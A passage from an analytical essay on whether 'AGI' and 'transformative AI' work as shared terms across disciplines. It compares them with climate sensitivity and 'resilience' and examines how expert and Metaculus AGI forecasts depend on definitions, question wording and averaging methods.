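The same three economists organised a volume of papers on TAI for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. Its contributors made the idea precise in different ways, which is the kind of movement Star had in mind. In the model of AGI that Restrepo wrote for the volume, machines can do all the work that growth depends on. Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb instead modelled TAI as a supply of artificial "geniuses" that can answer questions far from existing knowledge. Contributors could work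 on a common subject without first choosing between these versions, and each version was explicit enough for the others to criticise.

But most of the people involved were economists who already shared journals, mathematical tools and ideas about what makes a good model, so they would probably have understood each other under almost any title. The museum, by contrast, had to connect an evolutionary theorist with trappers who cared about the price of skins.

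Epoch AI's GATE model is a harder test because it combines the work of two fields. One part projects how much computing power goes into AI, a second converts that into the share of tasks AI can do, and a third calculates the effects on the economy. AI researchers can change the computing power needed for full automation, and economists can change how easily machines substitute for people, without either group having to rework the other's part. The second part works like one of Grinnell's forms because it puts one group's information into a format the other can use. The conversion may still be wrong, but outsiders can see which assumptions to dispute.

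### AGI

AGI also has a recognisable core. In a 2014 survey of the field, Ben Goertzel acknowledged that AGI researchers had no agreed definition but thought that nearly all of them shared a "core AGI hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, building a system with broad abilities that generalise well is a different kind of problem from building a narrow one. People can accept this and still disagree about memory, creativity or the number of tasks an AGI must be able to do.

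However, the shared core of "AGI" is less robust than that of "species". Biologists argue about how to define a species, but they agree on how to classify most specimens. Informed people disagree about even the most prominent candidates for AGI, as Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel do about today's language models. Such disagreement can make it harder for groups to work together using the term.

Experts from different fields have also worked together on AGI, for example on a 2025 report for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. The Council is a group of former Assembly presidents, so the report carries less authority than "UN report" might suggest. The futurist Jerome Glenn chaired the panel that wrote it. Its members came from several countries and included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

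The panel recommended a special session of the General Assembly on AGI to consider four proposals: an observatory to monitor progress, a certification system, a UN convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency. People with different ideas of AGI could support all four. But because the panel wrote as a group, the report gives little indication of whether Russell and Glenn meant the same thing by AGI. The observatory could probably operate without an agreed definition by tracking many abilities at once, but certifiers would need one to decide which systems required a certificate.

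The General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but the panel came out of an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact, and has a mandate that covers AI in general. The panel is therefore poor evidence that the expert report, or the term "AGI", got governments to act together.

The ten-domain definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is stronger evidence of people moving from a loose idea to a precise one. Bengio and Tallinn signed it a few months after the UN report. It distinguishes AGI from "replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Brynjolfsson also signed it, only a month after helping to define TAI by productivity, so he was evidently using different definitions for different purposes.

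Star and Griesemer were interested in people who belong to more than one group, because these people have to manage the differences between their groups. Brynjolfsson, Bengio and Tallinn each belong to more than one group. If many people in these projects do too, the term AGI could work as a boundary object even without a single definition.

Much less seems to have passed in the other direction. Nobody appears to have used the ten-domain scores to decide what the proposed UN observatory should monitor or whom a certification system should cover. AGI therefore only partly meets the third condition, and meets it less well than TAI does.

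### Climate sensitivity and "resilience"

Environmental science offers two precedents. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979, an American committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5–4.5°C, and international assessments kept that range for about two decades, even though the underlying science changed greatly.

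*Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), by Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues, concluded that scientists had kept the numbers the same by changing what the range meant. In 1990, for example, climate models gave results from 1.9 to 5.2°C, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) kept 1.5–4.5°C as its judgement of the plausible range. The paper argued that this stability helped climate modellers, policy analysts and officials work together, even though each group could understand the range somewhat differently.

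The range was useful because anyone could calculate with it. If *S* is the climate sensitivity and *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, the eventual warming from carbon dioxide is roughly

warming = *S* × log₂(*C*/280)

where 280 is the concentration before industrialisation. At 420 parts per million, the old range gives 0.9–2.6°C. A modeller might have read those limits as the spread of credible model results, and an official might have read them as the best and worst cases to plan for. They would still have got the same two numbers from the formula.

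AGI has no such quantity. Readers can't use the date in "AGI by 2030" in a calculation unless they know which event it refers to. TAI comes closer when people define it by a growth rate, though they disagree about which rate to use.

The stable range could also mislead people. Someone who saw the same figures in 1979 and 1995 could easily have concluded that scientists had learned nothing in between, or have mistaken the range for a formal statement of probability. The IPCC later specified how likely the true value was to lie inside its range, and in 2021 it narrowed the "likely" range to 2.5–4°C. It could narrow the range because climate sensitivity is a physical quantity that scientists can estimate more precisely with new evidence, whereas more evidence about AI won't settle whether "most" work in OpenAI's definition means 51% or 90%.

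Ecologists used "resilience" for an ecosystem's capacity to cope with disturbance, and the term then spread to cities, communities and whole economies. Bennett and colleagues cite it as a concept that "did not succeed" as a boundary object in sustainability research, because different groups' understandings of it didn't overlap enough.

That verdict is stronger than the one in the study they cite, *The Concept of Resilience in Recent Sustainability Research* (Nüchter, Abson and colleagues, 2021), which found it "unclear" whether resilience was useful in this role. The study analysed 112 well-cited papers from 2014 to 2018 and found four clusters with distinct vocabularies, covering livelihoods, measurement, governance and ecosystem conservation. In about a fifth of the papers, the meaning of resilience wasn't clear.

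The separate vocabularies are not strong evidence of failure, because boundary objects are supposed to let groups keep their own language. The same analysis of the Berkeley museum's papers would surely have put Kellogg's notes about stolen bait in a different cluster from Grinnell's theories. The lack of joint work is more worrying. Many of the papers aimed to help managers and decision-makers, yet 54% included no participation by practitioners or other affected people, and only 6% went beyond informing or consulting them. On this evidence, "resilience" falls short mainly on the second condition.

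"Resilience" may have a better record in other fields. *Making 'resilience' useful again* (Marchal, Michielsen and colleagues, 2023) argues that the resilience of health systems is an effective boundary object. The paper is a commentary, so it doesn't settle the matter, but a term could easily work in one field and fail in another.

The most practical proposal predates both of these papers. *Focusing the Meaning(s) of Resilience* (Brand and Jax, 2007; reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*) argues that vagueness can help people communicate across disciplines but can also hinder scientific progress. It recommends that ecologists use a narrow, measurable concept under a specific name, such as "ecosystem resilience", and keep the broader word for work between disciplines.

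AI researchers could do the same. A panel might meet to discuss "AGI", but a speaker who reported a result would have to specify a definition, such as "ten-domain AGI" or "Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's scale". This would stop people from switching definitions without noticing, though it would not settle which definition is best.

### When people don't know that they disagree

A strong criticism of "AGI" as a shared term is that it encourages people to think they agree when they don't. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues (2025), describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, including the "illusion of consensus". Researchers who all say they are working towards AGI seem to share a goal, although they may want very different systems for different reasons.

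Some evidence suggests that the apparent consensus is false. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% of respondents prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. An official who thought the whole field had agreed on AGI as its goal would have been mistaken. The survey doesn't show that researchers made the same mistake, since they may have known that their colleagues disagreed.

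In "generality debt", another of the six traps, a laboratory promises general intelligence but postpones deciding which abilities matter, and to whom. By the time it decides, it may have spent its money on data and designs that favour some abilities over others. Star and Griesemer's theory offers little support for waiting, because Grinnell decided what collectors had to write down before they went out. If he had waited until the specimens filled the museum, the missing habitat information would have been very hard to recover.

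In the worst case, each group believes that the other means the same thing by a term, but their meanings are incompatible. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) calls such a term a "counterfeit boundary object". It argues that groups using a genuine boundary object know that they understand it differently.

Psychological words about AI agents can mean different things to different people. A developer who says that a model "learned" something may mean that training changed its internal weights. A manager who hears that an agent "learns" may expect it to develop with experience, as an employee does, and may trust it with more work after a few good months. But if the agent's weights are fixed, its good record with familiar tasks may be weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones. Neither has reason to ask what the other means, because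 the word is so ordinary.

This applies to AGI only by imperfect analogy. Lasser-Chere and colleagues discuss words that bring hidden assumptions from an established discipline into a new one. The term "AGI" did not come from another discipline, although "intelligence" arguably did. Their work is also conceptual and doesn't measure how often people misunderstand each other.

The distinction between genuine and counterfeit objects may also be too neat. Van der Sluijs and colleagues thought that the different local meanings of climate sensitivity were partly tacit, yet the concept still helped people cooperate. Hidden differences may be tolerable as long as nobody's decision depends on them. For example, two officials who unknowingly mean different things by AGI can organise a conference together, but the difference would cause problems if they had to agree on which companies to inspect.

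Morris and colleagues, who developed Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, accept that the usual definitions are inadequate, but they want to improve the concept because people already use it to set goals, make predictions and discuss risks. Another argument for keeping the term is that researchers would still need some way to discuss systems with broad abilities, and a replacement might be just as vague, as "superintelligence" is.

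Another reply is Star and Griesemer's central claim that cooperation doesn't require consensus. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept this. They object to AGI as the main goal of AI research, and want researchers to state specific goals and pursue many of them at once. Participants in the Berkeley museum did roughly that, since they had their own goals and didn't all have to adopt Grinnell's. The two positions conflict only if a loose shared term tends to displace specific goals, and the museum example doesn't show whether "AGI" has that effect.

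Defenders can also point out that the disagreement about AGI is well known, since almost every serious article on the subject opens with a complaint that the term is unclear. Specialists are therefore unlikely to assume that they all mean the same thing by it. Busy legislators or investors are more likely to make that mistake, because they may hear only that an expert expects AGI in 2030.

TAI may be worse in this respect, even though it does better on the three conditions. According to Muehlhauser, most readers of Open Philanthropy's definition misunderstood it, and the phrase "industrial revolution" is so familiar that they had no obvious reason to check what it meant. The term could therefore work as a boundary object among economists who publish their equations, but only appear to work as one in a briefing for ministers.

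There is little direct evidence on either side. Nobody seems to have studied a project on AGI or TAI the way Star and Griesemer studied the museum, by tracing what each group wanted, what they exchanged and how they handled their differences. People have cooperated on joint reports and models under these terms, but that doesn't show that the terms helped, because money, friendship or a shared worry about AI might have brought the same people together under another name.

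A related study is under way on the narrower problem of assessing AI in the "regulatory sandboxes" that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up. In these sandboxes, companies can develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps companies, regulators and technical experts turn legal requirements into measurements, choose tests and look at the results together. The paper illustrates why the last step needs all three groups with a system that detects objects with 99% accuracy, which might be good enough for a security camera but unacceptable for a car that has to notice pedestrians.

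This is much closer to Grinnell's notebooks than anything people have built around AGI. It also works without the term, because everyone is looking at a particular system and law. Landa-Oregi and colleagues have left the qualitative evaluation of their tool for later, so it isn't yet known whether the tool improves cooperation.

A fairly cheap experiment could show whether AGI is a counterfeit object. Researchers could describe twenty imaginary systems to a group of engineers and a group of economists, then ask each person which systems are AGI and which ones the other group would call AGI. If the groups gave different answers but predicted each other's correctly, they would know that they disagreed and could allow for it. If most people expected the other group to share their own view, the result would be consistent with Lasser-Chere and colleagues' diagnosis. Officials and investors would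 probably be more revealing subjects, since they have had less practice with the competing definitions and often have to act on other people's forecasts.

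## How forecasts change with the definition

Expert forecasts for AGI range from 2028 to 2050, and the answer to a survey question about nearly the same thing was 2098. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The rest comes from differences between the milestones and from how researchers worded their questions.

### Current forecasts

The largest survey is the one Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a small research organisation. She and her colleagues ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, they invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of the replies.

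The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast, and the Metaculus dates below come from its list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. Brendan Halstead added his own in a follow-up that August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

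| Milestone | Wording | Who answered | When | 50% date | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| FAOL | "all occupations are fully automatable" | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 | None |
| AGI | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of human labour | Experts; superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2050; 2047 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |
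| Weakly general AI | One system passes four tests, including a school maths exam and a video game | About 1,800 Metaculus users | July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
| General AI | One system passes four harder tests, including one of robotics | About 1,900 Metaculus users | July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would sooner dismiss every human programmer it employs than give up AI for coding | Kokotajlo; Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2028; mid-2030 | Unclear |
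| Automated Coder | The same | Halstead | August 2026 | Before 2030 (60% by that January) | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |

The wording and conditions for HLMI and FAOL come from the 2023 round, and Grace and her colleagues have kept them much the same throughout the series. Kokotajlo and Lifland's condition is unclear because they had never decided whether to allow for governments slowing AI down, and some of the team had assumed no slowdown. They acknowledged this in August, when they also reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter.

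Two dates in the table can differ for three reasons. The forecasters may be predicting different events. They may be predicting the same event but hold different beliefs about AI. Or they may agree on both but give different answers because they were asked the question in different ways.

A forecast can also mislead if readers overlook its conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (half of 80%). They also put three-quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, which makes the overall chance about 60% by then. If the chance rises in a straight line between those dates, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but a headline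 of "AGI by 2050" would be several years too early.

### Tasks and occupations

The best evidence that wording matters comes from the 2023 round of Grace's survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey covered 2,778 researchers, about four times as many as the year before, and produced 1,714 usable forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 of full automation of labor (FAOL). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

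Those dates are in the wrong order. A hairdresser cuts hair, sweeps the floor, takes payments and decides when to order more shampoo. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these and therefore the hairdresser's job. Some customers may prefer a human, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore that kind of advantage in both questions and to consider feasibility, not adoption. HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL, so FAOL should arrive at the same time or earlier.

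Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of the two questions. Because different people answered each question, the 69-year gap doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted herself. But the two groups should have had similar beliefs about AI on average, so if the two milestones are the same event, the gap is an effect of framing.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, and only some of their possible explanations are about framing. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so some people who answered the FAOL question may have allowed for a war or a collapse. An occupation may also be more than a collection of tasks. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", in which case their forecasts were about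 different events.

The order of the questions may have mattered as well. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who has only read the words "every task".

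Another possibility is that people answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a careful review of the field, makes this mistake, saying that FAOL requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents hurrying through a long survey could easily have done the same.

Both dates moved earlier in the newer survey, to 2042 and 2098, but Portfolio reports that the researchers still find the reason for the gap unclear. The gap has narrowed in years, but not relative to how long respondents expect to wait.

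| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | Wait for FAOL compared with HLMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 times as long |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 times |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 times |

Researchers seem to have shortened both waits by similar proportions, while the effect of the wording stayed about the same. If they were becoming more consistent, the last column would be falling towards one.

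### Years or probabilities

Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked the question while keeping the definition of HLMI the same. They asked half of the respondents for the years in which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability at each. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 gives both versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

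The method of combining answers also affects the result. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves and found where the average reached 50%. If four of ten respondents were sure that HLMI would arrive by 2030 and the other six were sure that it wouldn't arrive before 2100, the average would stay at 40% from 2030 until 2100. If one of the six then joined the four, the average would reach 50% in 2030, and the combined forecast would move at least 70 years earlier. Real answers are much less extreme, but a large shift in the combined date still doesn't require most researchers to have changed their minds.

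The FAOL date is especially sensitive to the method. It was 93 years away in the 2023 survey, but half of the respondents usually gave no probability for anything more than 50 years away. Their forecasts beyond that point came from the fitted curve.

Forecasts of narrower achievements changed much less. For 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL. It is hard to see what researchers could have learned in a year that brought all human work decades closer but individual tasks only a year closer. The HLMI and FAOL dates are probably more useful as a rough sign of the direction of opinion than as estimates for planning.

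### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus users expect "weakly general AI" about four years before "general AI". Both questions require a single system that can do everything on a list, not a bundle of specialised programs, but the lists differ.

| Ability | Weakly general AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test good enough for the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
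| Language or knowledge | Score 90% at working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a multiple-choice test called MMLU, and 90% on average |
| Maths or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming test at the first attempt |
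| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware |

The robotics clause probably explains much of the four-year difference, since a model could excel at every kind of office work and still be unable to fit small plastic parts together. The Turing test could also cause delay, because a machine that can pass as human in a five-minute chat may fail when an expert questions it for two hours. The other two clauses matter less because leading models were already averaging about 90% on MMLU by 2025, and programming is one of AI's strongest skills.

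Users who forecast 2028 for weakly general AI may partly be predicting when someone will run all the tests on one system under the right conditions, not just when a system could pass them. Current models easily reach the required standard in school maths, but developers train them on much of the internet, which contains many SAT exams, and rarely publish a full list of their training data. AI companies also have little reason to test a new model on a video game from 1984.

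### Same date, different events

Matching dates can be as misleading as conflicting ones, because the forecasts may be about different milestones. Metaculus users expect weakly general AI, which must be able to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, in August 2028. Kokotajlo's April forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028. Based on what it calls tentative extrapolations, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) forecasts that AI will carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. An AI could meet the coding milestone without being able to play the game, or play the game without being able to plan months of research.

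The Automated Coder milestone is also hard to observe. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that, as of November 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to its codebase. That isn't enough to meet the milestone, because Anthropic might still prefer losing Claude to losing every engineer who tells it what to build and checks the results. No company has to make this choice, so outsiders have to guess what it would choose.

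The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a cleaner comparison of different events because the same people forecast more than one. They used statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at Level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of being at Level 9 and an 11% chance of being at Level 10.

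These levels roughly match two published definitions of transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition would include Level 8 and above, so the experts' forecasts would give it a 70% chance by 2040. Karnofsky's is closer to Level 9 and above, which would lower the chance to 35%. A newspaper could therefore use the same answers to report either that experts think transformative AI is likely by 2040 or that they think it is unlikely.

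The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2039 was about 20% (a quarter of 80%). They apparently think AI could change the world as much as agriculture did before most would agree that it was AGI. That fits Ajeya Cotra's view that TAI could come before AGI. The comparison is inexact because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. A few very high answers can raise an average without affecting a median.

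### Different forecasters

These forecasts come from groups of people that only partly overlap. Grace surveys researchers who publish at academic venues. Portfolio reports that her team thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less there. The Forecasting Research Institute selects its panel from several professions, while Metaculus users volunteer. The AI Futures forecasts come from three people who work closely together and specialise in scenarios of rapid progress.

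Differences between these groups can hide or reverse the effect of a definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI in most respects, because it excludes physical work, allows the AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks, and lets it cost five times as much as a person. It should come first, but the institute's experts put it in 2050, eight years after the date AI researchers gave for HLMI, even though the experts answered in 2026 and had more than a year of extra evidence of rapid progress.

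The institute's panel probably gave a later date because it is more cautious than the researchers Grace surveyed, though its question may also have contributed. The question requires a majority of panellists to agree that AGI exists, which could happen years after a system first meets the criteria. The criteria also require a commercial product, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible.

Forecasts of what a panel will conclude are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected its account of an earlier question after criticism from a blogger called titotal. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario, but the institute had presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario. These claims are different because someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid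 scenario and also certain that those panellists will be wrong.

The institute's latest article has a smaller inconsistency. A footnote describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but the main text only requires it to beat the 90th percentile. The best surgeon or lawyer is far above the 90th percentile, so anyone who copies the footnote will give 2050 as the date for a much harder milestone.

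### Disagreement under one definition

Agreeing on a definition would still leave a wide spread. In October 2026, the website Cybernews gave 103 AI researchers one definition of AGI: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports these answers:

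- 22.3% thought that AGI already existed.
- 24.3% expected it within two years.
- 19.4% expected it in three to five years.
- 3.9% thought it was impossible.

The sample is small, and 3.9% is only four people. The researchers may also have interpreted "a wide range" and "well-trained" differently, so they may have been forecasting different events despite using the same definition. But they also disagreed about the technology. About half thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while a fifth thought current methods were enough.

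A more exact milestone leaves less room for interpretation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the general public. All three groups were forecasting the same threshold on the same test, so the nine-year gap between their medians must come mostly from what they know and believe about AI.

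The same survey suggests that the panel tends to be too cautious about the near future. At the end of April, the experts' median forecast for the longest such task AI would manage by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the public's was three hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. This is a reason to suspect the panel's date for AGI is also too late, though software tasks are only a small part of the institute's definition.

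The AI Futures forecasts show how specialists who use the same definition and much the same model can disagree. In their simplest method, they estimate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that the gain above normal speed doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift needed for an Automated Coder, and *d* is the doubling time, then

time until Automated Coder = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

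In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the uplift for an Automated Coder would be 20, and that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in spring 2028.

The present uplift may be the least certain of these numbers. The evidence Kokotajlo considered ranged from 1.04 in a METR study, which he treated as a lower bound, to an average of 4 in an internal Anthropic survey. With his other estimates unchanged, an uplift of 4 puts the Automated Coder in autumn 2027, while 1.04 puts it in spring 2030. Forecasters who disagree only about how much AI helps programmers now can therefore differ by more than two years.

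New evidence hasn't settled this kind of disagreement. METR published an investigation of Anthropic in November 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes it in detail. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that many people shortened their timelines in response. All the entries in the table of current forecasts predate the investigation, so the near-term ones in particular may be out of date.

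Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. It argues that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. The two findings are compatible if AI is improving quickly at well-specified tasks but more slowly at messy ones. An Automated Coder has to handle both, so its arrival date depends on which kind of work holds it back. People can debate that using evidence without first settling a definition.

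The order of forecasters, from earliest prediction to latest, can change with the milestone. The AI Futures Project also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected the Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did but the top-expert AI later. Whether the commenter expected "AGI" sooner than Lifland did therefore depends on which milestone the term refers to.

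A single forecaster's uncertainty differs from disagreement between forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's typical expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. That 26-year range would exist even if every expert had given identical answers. Individual researchers' forecasts of HLMI also differed from one another, and *2022 AI expert survey results* notes that somebody endorsed almost every combination of date and probability. Researchers may underestimate this disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and 10% answered "a lot".

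### What an average date means

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, by Tom Adamczewski, merges the HLMI and FAOL answers from the 2023 survey into a single estimate. Adamczewski found that the HLMI dates had received far more attention than the FAOL ones, and he thought the lack of one headline result left room for selective interpretation. He also gives the range covered by the middle half of individual forecasts, to show how much they disagree.

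Merging the answers makes sense if the questions about tasks and occupations ask about the same event, because each wording biases the answer in its own direction and an average at least avoids relying entirely on one. But if respondents had different events in mind, such as feasibility for HLMI and adoption for FAOL, the average isn't a forecast of either.

The combined forecast also depends on how the two questions are weighted. If each question counts equally, the average of 2047 and 2116 is 2081 or 2082. If each respondent counts equally, the average is about 2068, because more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question. Adamczewski combined whole probability curves rather than just these two dates, but he had to choose weights too. The two averages differ by about 13 years only because Grace and colleagues assigned more people to one question than to the other.

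Averaging dates for clearly different milestones is worse. The midpoint of Metaculus's two dates is September 2030, two years after its users expect weakly general AI and two years before they expect general AI. Adding more forecasts doesn't help, because the average depends on which milestones are included. The dates for HLMI (2042), the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI (2050) and Metaculus's general AI (2032) average to 2041. Including Kokotajlo's 2028 date for the Automated Coder moves this "expected AGI" date to 2038, even though nobody has changed a forecast.

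## Whether forecasts under different definitions can be compared

Averaging can't turn forecasts of several milestones into a forecast of one, but other methods might. Someone who complains that AGI forecasts "can't be compared" could mean any of three things:

- The forecasts are about different events.
- Nobody has converted one forecast into the terms of another.
- No conversion is possible.

Forecasters often predict different events, as the two Metaculus questions show. If no method exists for converting one forecast into another, someone could still develop one. The forecasts are incommensurable in Thomas Kuhn's sense only if no conversion is possible, and a long list of definitions isn't enough to show that.

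### Kuhn's argument and the replies to it

As a graduate student in the 1940s, Kuhn couldn't understand how someone as able as Aristotle had written so much apparent nonsense about motion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the text made sense to him once he saw that Aristotle's word for motion covered many kinds of change, including growth and decay. In his later account, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn says two theories are incommensurable when they can't both be fully translated into a common language.

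Scientific terms come in groups that people have to learn together, so a longer dictionary wouldn't help. Students learn what "mass" means partly from Newton's second law, which already contains the word. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the sun was a planet and the Earth wasn't, so "planets orbit the sun" made no sense. A follower of Ptolemy couldn't add Copernicus's meaning of "planet" to his own, because the sun would then both be and not be a planet.

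Kuhn's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests, since he insisted that people can compare incommensurable theories and that a historian can become bilingual by learning the older vocabulary. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (Sankey, 1993) traces how he moved from a broad clash of methods, perceptions and concepts to a failure of translation between small groups of terms. McDowell (2025) disputes that this was a retreat, arguing that the thesis had always been local. Kuhn also came to think that neighbouring specialities in the same period could be incommensurable, so his argument could in principle apply to engineers and economists.

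In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) objected that people can describe how two viewpoints differ only if they can plot both on a common system. Kuhn, for example, had explained old science well in modern English. Davidson accepted that translation can fail in places, but thought this could happen only against a background of successful translation. He also thought that no general principle could settle whether someone who seems to disagree has different beliefs or different concepts.

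His example is a companion who sees a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, which has its rear mast further back. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently. The same reasoning applies to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who says that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He knows what those models couldn't do, so he probably uses "AGI" to mean something less demanding and isn't mistaken about their abilities.

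In *Incommensurability*, Sankey (2006) gives two reasons why this objection doesn't fully defeat Kuhn. The translation failures Kuhn describes affect only part of a theory's vocabulary, not a whole language, and a person can understand something without being able to translate it.

In *Genes*, Kitcher (1982) suggests instead looking at what people were referring to. Chemists first used "acid" for certain sample substances and later for compounds that can give up hydrogen ions. Early geneticists all used "gene" for pieces of chromosome, though they divided the chromosomes differently. A word can therefore refer to different things on different occasions, but a later scientist can still work out, in her own language, what an earlier one meant each time.

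Most definitions of AGI need even less work than that. An economist can understand a score of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains without adopting their theory of intelligence, and an engineer can understand growth of 10% a year. A system could be AGI on one definition and not on the other without contradiction, just as a person can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player.

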